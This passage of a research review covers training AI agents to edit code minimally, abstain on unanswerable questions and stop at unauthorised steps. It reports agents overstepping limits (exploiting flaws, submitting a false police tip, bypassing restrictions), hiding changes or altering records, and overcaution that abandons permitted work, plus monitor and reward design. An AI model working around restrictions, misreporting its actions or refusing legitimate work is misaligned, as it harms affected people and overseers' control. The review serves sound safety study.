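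Supervised fine-tuning looks better in these results than in the comparison by Zhu and colleagues. Even the plain version cut the average edit to 94 characters, with a success rate of 6.1%. Yang and colleagues trained on 1,535 real corrections to programming exercises, which are more varied than a fixed list of injected changes, and that variety may matter as much as the training method. However, they averaged each model's edit sizes over only the bugs it solved, so the models are not compared on identical sets of bugs.

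### Learning to shrink a finished patch

All of these methods train the model that writes the repair. Luo and colleagues instead trained RECAP to shorten patches that other systems had already written, so a team can keep using a powerful agent that it can't retrain. Training RECAP required pairs of bloated and concise patches for the same bug, which are rare in real projects.

The researchers therefore made the bloated versions themselves. They took developers' patches from the SWE-bench training set, had GPT-5.2 select the concise ones, and kept a sample of 2,054. GPT-5.2 then inflated these patches without removing the fix, following a list of bad habits such as replacing a simple condition with elaborate logic, rewriting a whole function, or adding comments about unchanged code. For a second set of bloated patches, GPT-5.2 wrote long fixes from scratch, and the researchers kept the longest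 of ten. RECAP learned to turn both kinds into the developers' patch. This is like inserting useless lines into a function and training a model to delete them, except that the added material resembles what coding agents write.

Some patches need no shortening, so the training set also included identity pairs, in which the correct output equals the input. Of the 1,643 base examples for supervised fine-tuning, 328 (a fifth) were identity pairs. Each of the others came with two bloated patches and so became two training examples, which raised the SWE-bench total to 2,958 and lowered the identity pairs' share to about 11%. Luo and colleagues added 1,760 easier examples from other sources, including commits that mixed a bug fix with unrelated changes.

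Training began with supervised fine-tuning, first on single functions and then on whole projects. The second stage was DPO on 822 pairs, with the developers' patch as the preferred answer and a longer patch by the fine-tuned model as the rejected one. The table shows the effect of each stage on patches from four agents on the 500-task benchmark, averaged across the agents.

| Version of the patches | Lines changed, compared with developers | Tasks solved |
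|---|---|---|
| As the agents wrote them | +242% | 325 |
| Shortened by the untrained model | +37% | 293 |
| Shortened after supervised fine-tuning | +15% | 276 |
| Shortened after fine-tuning and DPO | +4% | 332 |

Supervised fine-tuning taught the model to write shorter patches, but also to cut code that the fix needed. DPO more than reversed the resulting losses. Luo and colleagues attribute this to DPO teaching the model not to cut too aggressively, but every rejected patch was longer than the developers' own, so no pair directly penalised cutting too much. The rejected patches may often have been wrong as well as long, in which case the pairs would also have taught correctness. The researchers did not train a version without identity pairs, so it is unknown how much those pairs contributed.

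The totals hide movement in both directions.

| Agent | Lines changed before | Lines changed after | Working patches broken | Failed patches repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agentless | +18% | −10% | 27 | 31 |
| SWE-agent | +691% | +25% | 19 | 43 |
| Moatless | +133% | +5% | 28 | 24 |
| OpenHands | +127% | −3% | 19 | 23 |

RECAP broke 93 of the 1,300 working patches, about 7%, and repaired 121 that had failed. SWE-agent wrote by far the longest patches and gained the most, which suggests that some of its unneeded edits were stopping the fix from working. In another mode, RECAP runs tests on the shortened patch and returns the original if they fail. That mode solved 23 to 42 more tasks per agent than the original patches did. However, it used the same benchmark tests that decide the score, and a team with a new bug report would not have them.

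Luo and colleagues also ran AdaPatcher and PRepair on these tasks. Both solved between 49 and 102 fewer tasks than the agents' original patches did. They were at a disadvantage because they had to write each patch from scratch with a small model and were designed for single functions. The result still suggests that success on short functions does not carry over easily to whole projects.

### Files that should stay as they are

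An example of leaving code alone can be a single unchanged file rather than a whole patch. *SWE-RL* (Wei, Duchenne and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning to train a 70-billion-parameter model on merged pull requests. In early experiments, each prompt contained only the files the developers had changed. Models trained this way edited every file they were given and could not handle files irrelevant to the fix. Jimenez and colleagues had noticed the same problem when they fine-tuned models for SWE-bench.

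To reduce this bias, Wei and colleagues had another language model list files that were relevant to each pull request but not modified by the developers, and they added the contents of those files to the prompts. The correct response is to leave these files unchanged. The record of each pull request already showed which files the developers had left alone, but the first version of the training data omitted this information.

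The reward also discourages needless edits. It measures how similar the model's patch is to the developers' patch, on a scale from 0 to 1, with −1 for an answer in the wrong format. The similarity is twice the amount of matching text divided by the combined length of the two patches. If a model reproduces a developers' patch of 100 characters and adds 100 more, the reward is 200/300, or 0.67. A different but equally good fix also loses reward, because the reward compares text and doesn't run any tests. The researchers removed pull requests with no changes, so although the model saw many files that needed no edit, every project it saw needed at least one.

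### What unchanged sentences do in grammar correction

Researchers in grammar correction have dealt with this problem for much longer. Their data pair each language learner's sentence with a corrected version, which is identical to the original when the sentence had no errors. These identity pairs occur naturally in the data, whereas someone has to add them to datasets of merged patches.

For years, researchers often deleted unchanged sentences from the training data. Neural networks trained from scratch on grammar data tended to correct too little, and removing these sentences made them catch more errors. Language models tend to correct too much, rewriting correct sentences to make them more fluent. So Staruch, Graliński and Dzienisiewicz (2025), in *Adapting LLMs for Minimal-edit Grammatical Error Correction*, tested whether removing unchanged sentences still made sense. They trained Google's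 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model on three versions of the data, one with no unchanged sentences, one with the natural share of about a third, and one with about 60%. To get the largest share, they used each corrected sentence, such as "Alice has a cat", as both input and output.

They also tried training in two steps, first on sentences with errors and then on correct sentences only, at a low learning rate so that each example shifted the model only slightly. The table converts the published precision and recall into numbers of changes for a text with 100 errors. A change counts as wrong if it does not match the annotators' correction, so a few of the wrong changes may be acceptable alternatives.

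| Training data | Errors corrected | Wrong changes |
|---|---|---|
| No unchanged sentences | 59 | 38 |
| About a third unchanged | 57 | 26 |
| About 60% unchanged | 53 | 21 |
| Errors first, then only correct sentences, lowest learning rate | 58 | 30 |
| The same, at three times that rate | 49 | 17 |
| The same, at five times that rate | 25 | 6 |

The first unchanged sentences in the training data helped the most. Keeping them at their natural share of a third removed 12 wrong changes but lost two corrections. Raising the share to 60% removed about four more wrong changes and lost about four more corrections. Chen and colleagues found a similar trade-off with no-edit samples in Ant Group's code editor.

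In the second step, restraint can quickly turn into over-abstention. A model that trains only on correct sentences learns only to leave text alone. At the highest learning rate, the model missed three quarters of the errors. Staruch and colleagues warn that small changes in the learning rate have large effects and that each new model or dataset needs its own tuning.

Identity pairs also depend on good labels. When the researchers used another language model to tidy the spacing in their data, it corrected mistakes that the annotators had missed. They estimate from a manual check that at least 5% to 6% of the sentences in the three datasets had wrong annotations. Using such a sentence as an identity pair teaches the model to ignore a real error. A program that passes its tests can cause the same problem if it contains a bug the tests don't catch.

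Scoring in this field also accounts for inaction. The standard score for minimal corrections weights avoiding wrong changes more heavily than finding errors, because a wrong correction harms a learner more than a missed one. A system that changes nothing still scores zero, because it finds no errors. On a different test, which measures fluency by overlap with human corrections, Staruch and colleagues list the uncorrected text as a baseline. It scores 40.5, while the human corrections average 62.4 when scored against one another, so much of any system's score comes from words it left alone. Researchers who build systems to correct machine translations use a similar baseline, the unedited translation, and a system that edits too freely can score below it.

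Recent work tries to get the same restraint from language models without training them. *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections* (2026) reports that prompted models systematically overcorrect. Listing the permitted types of correction helped the strongest models, and putting several sentences into one prompt made models from several families edit less. With both techniques, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 78.32 on a standard test, 0.38 points below the best single fine-tuned model, a larger version of Gemma 2 trained by Staruch and colleagues. *Edit-level Majority Voting Mitigates Over-Correction in LLM-based Grammatical Error Correction* (2026) uses voting to choose which individual edits to keep, and raising the vote threshold leaves only the edits the model is most confident in.

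*Leveraging What's Overfixed* (2025) deliberately overcorrects to catch more errors, then corrects the result. When a prompted language model did the second step, overall performance fell. RECAP's untrained version had the same trouble with patches, removing useful changes along with needless ones.

The experience with grammar suggests that developers should choose the share of identity pairs according to the mistakes their starting model makes. A model that edits too much may need more of them than one that edits too little. For code repair, the reward used by Zhu and colleagues would work with identity pairs unchanged. If a function is already correct, the known fix is no change, so leaving it alone earns 0.1 and any edit earns less. But all 4,141 of their training programs contained bugs, and the training data for PRepair, AdaPatcher and PAFT also consisted of broken programs. Those models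 were trained to make small changes to code that needed one, so the results do not show how they would respond to a report of a bug that had already been fixed.

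## Can agents learn to decline a task or stop partway?

As with stale bug reports, an agent may need to hold back when a question has no answer, when the next step of a task needs permission it lacks, or when a file it could change belongs to someone else. Researchers have tested rewards for abstaining mainly on questions, because a program can mark an answer right or wrong. Judging whether an agent should have stopped partway through a task requires deciding what it had permission to do, and there is much less evidence on how to train agents to stop in these cases.

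### Questions that have no answer

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 language models on 20 datasets of questions that a model should not simply answer. Some have a false premise, such as who won a race that never took place. Others leave out a necessary detail, depend on opinion, or have no known answer. Larger models were hardly better at abstaining. Fine-tuning for reasoning made abstention 24% worse on average, even in maths and science, which developers explicitly train reasoning models on.

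The usual reward may explain much of this. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a correct answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0, so guessing never earns less than admitting ignorance. Likewise, if every training task needs a code change, an empty patch always earns 0. The comparison of models with and without reasoning training is stronger evidence for this explanation than FixedBench, but reasoning training changes much more than a model's willingness to guess.

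Agents sometimes fail to notice a problem, but they can also notice it and continue anyway. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models internally distinguish solvable problems from unsolvable ones but often answer the unsolvable ones anyway. Similarly, Claude Sonnet 4.6 sometimes edited the code on FixedBench after stating that the bug was already fixed.

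Warning a model that mistakes will be penalised may not be enough to make it abstain when it should. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, gave 11 leading models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, questions in school maths, medicine and graduate-level science. The prompt allowed abstention, stated a penalty of between 1 and 100 points for a wrong answer, and told the model to maximise its expected score. The models typically abstained on fewer than 1% of questions and got more than 10% wrong. With a penalty of 100, a model that answers everything and gets 10% wrong averages −9.1 points per question, while a model that never answers scores 0.

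Permission to abstain worked much better on FixedBench than on exam questions. A FixedBench agent can run the program to check whether the bug exists, whereas a model answering an exam question has to judge its own reliability. The FixedBench prompt also specified exactly when to stop. With the penalty prompt, the model had to work that out from the numbers.

### Rewards for "I don't know"

Mohamadi and colleagues changed the reward instead. A correct answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer earns −λ. As with Cursor's reward for showing suggestions, the penalty sets a threshold. A model that is right with probability p does best to answer only when

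p > λ/(1 + λ).

With λ = 1, the model should answer when it is more likely to be right than wrong. With λ = 10, it should answer only if it is at least 91% confident, and with λ = 100, at least 99%. With λ = 0, which is the usual reward, it should always answer.

The researchers first trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters on logic puzzles about islanders who either always lie or always tell the truth. Without a penalty, the model answered nearly every puzzle and got about 15% wrong. With the penalty set at λ = 1, its wrong answers fell below 2%, and it abstained selectively, on about 60% of the hard puzzles and 10% of the easy ones.

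With λ = 20, the model stopped answering altogether, even though it could have scored higher by answering some puzzles. Abstaining on every puzzle earns 0 points, while the model trained with λ = 10 averaged 0.559 points per puzzle when Mohamadi and colleagues scored it with a penalty of 20 for each wrong answer. The λ = 20 model probably stopped answering because models make many mistakes early in training, so a heavy penalty teaches them to abstain before they have learned to solve the puzzles. Once a model stops answering, it gets no more practice. The λ = 10 model nearly stopped answering too. Its abstention rate on easy puzzles rose to 97% around step 80 of training, then fell to 10% by step 300.

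A larger model with 4 billion parameters showed a similar but less clear trade-off on difficult competition maths. The abstention rate for λ = 1 and the share of correct answers for λ = 10 are calculated from the other published figures.

| Penalty in training, λ | Correct | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.6% | almost none | 11.4% |
| 1 | 87.6% | about 6% | 6.25% |
| 10 | about 63% | 34.4% | 2.75% |

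The small penalty removed about five wrong answers for each correct one lost. But raising λ from 1 to 10 lost about seven correct answers for each additional wrong one avoided, which is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does more than seven times as much harm as a correct answer does good.

A developer would prefer to train one model and state the penalty in the prompt, so that the same model could answer homework questions more readily than medical ones. Mohamadi and colleagues tried this by varying the penalty during training. The resulting model's abstention rate rose with the stated penalty, but by only 8 percentage points, compared with 34 across the separately trained models. A model trained on the average penalty did slightly better. For now, the developer has to choose how cautious a model should be before training it.

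Every problem in these experiments had a correct answer, so the models learned to decline questions they found hard rather than questions that were flawed. A developer could add questions with false premises and treat any straightforward answer as wrong. The reward would also need to change so that identifying the false premise earns more than saying "I don't know," which is a poor reply to someone who has the facts wrong.

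### Passing the question on

Abstaining is less of a problem when the question can be passed on. Mohamadi and colleagues ordered five of their trained models from most to least cautious and passed each question along until one of them answered. On the maths problems, this gave 90.0% correct answers with an average of 1.58 attempts per question. Taking the most common answer from 16 attempts by the model trained without a penalty gave 91.05%, but required about ten times as many attempts.

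However, the full sequence loses much of the caution. It ends with the model that never learned to abstain, and it got 10.0% of the problems wrong. Without that last model, the sequence got 6.9% wrong and 88.5% correct, and left 4.6% unanswered, which is close to what the λ = 1 model achieved alone.

Asking the same model again has a similar effect. On the logic puzzles, repeating a question until the λ = 1 model answered, up to 64 times, raised correct answers from 77.5% to 92.5% but also raised wrong answers. An agent that retries every time it declines gradually loses the benefit of declining. Retrying is also a bad idea when the premise is false, because no number of attempts will produce a correct answer.

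### Choosing which bugs to attempt

Google has tested abstention on bugs in its own code. *Abstain and Validate* (Cambronero, Tufano and colleagues, 2025) adds one filter before a repair agent runs and another after. In the first, a language model reads only the title and description of a bug report and estimates the agent's chance of success. If the estimate is below 50%, the agent does not start. The model's instructions list five signs of a promising report, including a clear problem, a precise location in the code and a way to reproduce the fault.

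The filter evaluates patches once the agent has finished them. After ordinary build and test checks, a language model that hasn't seen the real fix describes what a correct fix should do. In a second call, the model compares the patch with this description and gives a verdict and a confidence score.

The researchers used 174 bugs that people had reported and Google's programmers had since fixed, each with a hidden test. The agent made 20 attempts at each bug. The last column below is calculated assuming a developer looks at one remaining patch per bug.

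| Filters | Bugs left | Patches that work | Working patches seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 174 | 11% | about 20 |
| Abstention | 39 | 21% | about 8 |
| Abstention, then a yes-or-no verdict | 33 | 29% | about 10 |
| Abstention, then the top quarter by confidence | 25 | 35% | about 9 |
| Abstention, then the top tenth by confidence | 12 | 53% | about 6 |

With the strictest setting, a developer reads 12 patches and finds about six that work, instead of reading 174 to find 20. But this setting also discards about 14 working patches, mostly at the first filter. The patch filter can recover some, because it selects from several attempts at the same bug.

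The abstention filter rejected more fixable bugs than it accepted. The agent fixed 47 of the 174 bugs at least once in its 20 attempts, but the published rates imply that the filter accepted only about 17 of those 47. It did better on the bugs that the agent never fixed, accepting 16.5% of them. It also favoured well-written reports, accepting ones that averaged 1,239 characters and rejecting ones that averaged 772. A user who describes a simple fault badly may therefore never get a patch.

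Agents need less caution when they have better evidence about a bug. On 50 bugs found by automatic checking tools, each with a test that reproduces the fault, developers who read four patches that passed the test would have found an acceptable one 74% of the time. The patch filter did worse with the same number of patches. On another 198 bugs, all crashes with a record of where the program failed, the strictest patch filter raised the share of acceptable patches from 38% to 62%.

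Cambronero and colleagues assume that someone has already confirmed that each bug needs a code change, so their system declines bugs the agent would probably fail to fix, not bugs that no longer exist. The restraint comes from prompts and thresholds around the agent, which makes the filter easy to adjust. But the agent learns nothing from the bugs that are filtered out, so it is as likely as before to attempt a fix for any report that gets through.

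### When the next step is not allowed

An agent can accept a reasonable task and then find that it cannot finish without doing something it isn't permitted to do. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, accessed data that required a token or a fee, and got around limits in its own tool for reading web pages. In most cases, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations.

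Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on 18 July Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a form to police with a false tip about an unsolved homicide in Philadelphia. It had been assigned to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. Such an assignment calls for an action on every page, so the agent has to recognise for itself that some pages are unsuitable.

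When agents go too far, they seem to do so more because they persist with the assigned task than because they pursue a separate aim. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* identifies willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task as an alignment issue. Anthropic reviewed incidents during cybersecurity tests and found that its models never departed from the exercises they had been given, although they sometimes tried to stop. In UK AI Security Institute tests with Anthropic's usual safeguards disabled, Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

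Anthropic's response includes a classifier outside the agent that now detects attempts to escape a test environment and unexpected internet access. When it detects either, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. This limits the damage even if the model hasn't learned to stop, but only for the kinds of behaviour the classifier recognises.

Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, published in September 2026, requires a model to fail a task rather than work around the rules, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) reports that the 37-page draft is meant to guide the development of models in 2027 and beyond. Microsoft asked for comments on the draft and had not yet used it in training, so no results show whether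 a model can learn the rule from it.

### Turning the rule into a reward

Microsoft's rule reverses the usual ranking, in which a finished task beats an unfinished one. The reward that Zhu and colleagues used had the same effect on very large repairs, where few users would want it. Users would want the ranking reversed when an agent finishes a task by breaking into something.

A developer who trains for this ranking needs a way to detect the workarounds. Suppose that finishing a task earns 1 and that stopping at a blocked step and reporting it earns v. A monitor flags steps that look unauthorised, and a flagged step ends the task with a reward of −c. If the monitor catches a share d of workarounds, a workaround that would finish the task has an expected reward of 1 − d(1 + c). Stopping is better only when

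d > (1 − v)/(1 + c).

With v = 0.2 and a penalty of c = 1, the monitor has to catch more than 40% of workarounds. Raising the penalty to 9 lowers that threshold to 8%. A heavy penalty therefore looks like an easy substitute for a good monitor.

But monitors also raise false alarms. If the monitor wrongly flags a share f of permitted steps, an agent taking a permitted step that would finish the task has an expected reward of 1 − f(1 + c). Once f exceeds the same threshold, 1/(1 + c), the agent does better to stop even when it has permission. With the penalty c at 9, the agent would learn to give up on legitimate work if the monitor flagged more than one permitted step in ten. Training gives the right behaviour only if the threshold lies above the false-alarm rate and below the detection rate, so a heavier penalty helps only when false alarms are rare.

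Rewarding an agent for stopping can also make it give up too easily. If the agent earns 0.5 for stopping at any obstacle, it will abandon every task that it expects to finish by permitted means less than half the time. Obstacles include both a missing software package that the agent may install and a locked account that it may not open. The developer should reward stopping only when the task can't be finished by permitted means, so someone has to build tasks of that kind.

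Tasks meant to teach an agent when to stop would work best in pairs. In one version, the user has given the agent access to the records it needs. In the other, the request is identical but the agent lacks that access. An agent trained only on the second version could learn to stop whenever a task mentions records.

### Leaving other people's work alone

An agent may have full permission to edit a project and still destroy something its user wanted to keep. For example, a programmer might fix a configuration file by hand while the agent works on another part of the program. The agent then runs the tests, finds a change it does not recognise in the file, and restores the old version. If the tests pass either way, an ordinary reward does not penalise the agent for undoing the fix.

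Published figures suggest that newer models take fewer destructive actions. *Reckless Agentic Behavior* summarizes Anthropic's system card (a developer's report on tests of a model) for Claude Mythos Preview. It gives results from two tests of destructive actions.

| Test | Earlier model | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Destructive actions, total failures | 25.0% (Claude Opus 4.5) | 0.8% |
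| Destructive behaviour in Claude Code, with a prefilled start | 40–48% (Claude Opus 4.6) | 18–25% |

Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent. Prefilling means the testers write the beginning of the model's output, so the model may have to abandon a course of action it appears to have already chosen. The much higher failure rates in the prefilled test suggest that stopping partway is harder than never starting, although the tests differ in other ways and use different earlier models for comparison. The models compared also differ in much more than their training against destructive actions, so the results do not show which part of the training helped.

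Anthropic monitored the same model and found that it circumvented restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions. A completion is one output from the model, and a long task may involve hundreds. If the rate were exactly 0.01% and cases occurred independently, a task with 200 completions would have about a 2% chance of including at least one. The true chance could be much lower, since 0.01% is only an upper limit.

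Protecting a user's edits is easier to train than most kinds of restraint, because a program can check the result and nobody has to judge whether the agent acted reasonably. A simulated user changes some files while the agent works, and the agent earns its reward only if the task is finished and those changes are still there. But an agent can pass by never touching a file the user has edited, even when the task requires it. The training tasks should therefore include some where the agent has to work around the user's changes in the same file, and others where the user asks the agent to undo them.

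A model can likewise have a low rate of destructive actions because it avoids all deletion, including clean-up that the user asked for. Developers who report how often a model destroys something should also report how often it completes requested deletions, as Ebrahimi and colleagues did for the model they trained on deletions.

### Does restraint in one situation carry over to another?

Restraint carries over between similar tasks. Mohamadi and colleagues trained models on one collection of medical exam questions and found the same trade-off between mistakes and abstentions on another collection that the models had not seen. However, both collections had the same format, subject and option of saying "I don't know".

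Learning to stop for one reason seems to transfer much less well to other reasons for stopping. Robots that Jang and colleagues trained to stay still after an empty instruction moved anyway when asked for a missing object. In a post on its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic reports substantial progress on its original tests of whether models would resort to blackmail, but also describes agents altering records, hiding a code change, mislabelling a transcript and coaching a human to act for them. Training may have made these failures rarer too, but the post presents case studies and doesn't compare rates before and after training.

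Unwanted habits appear to spread more easily. Training models to reason on answerable problems made them worse at declining unanswerable questions. By contrast, Cheung and colleagues attributed models' excessive preference for inaction in moral dilemmas to the fine-tuning that turns them into chatbots. The prompt that made coding agents leave fixed bugs alone also made them abandon more half-fixed bugs. In each case, the model seems to have become either more willing or less willing to act in general, without getting better at telling when it should.

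Suppose a model trained to decline unanswerable questions also stops more often at locked accounts. It may have learned something about permission, or it may simply stop more often everywhere. A developer can tell which by also testing it on accounts it is allowed to open. If it stops more often at those too, the training has made it more passive, and it will leave legitimate work unfinished.
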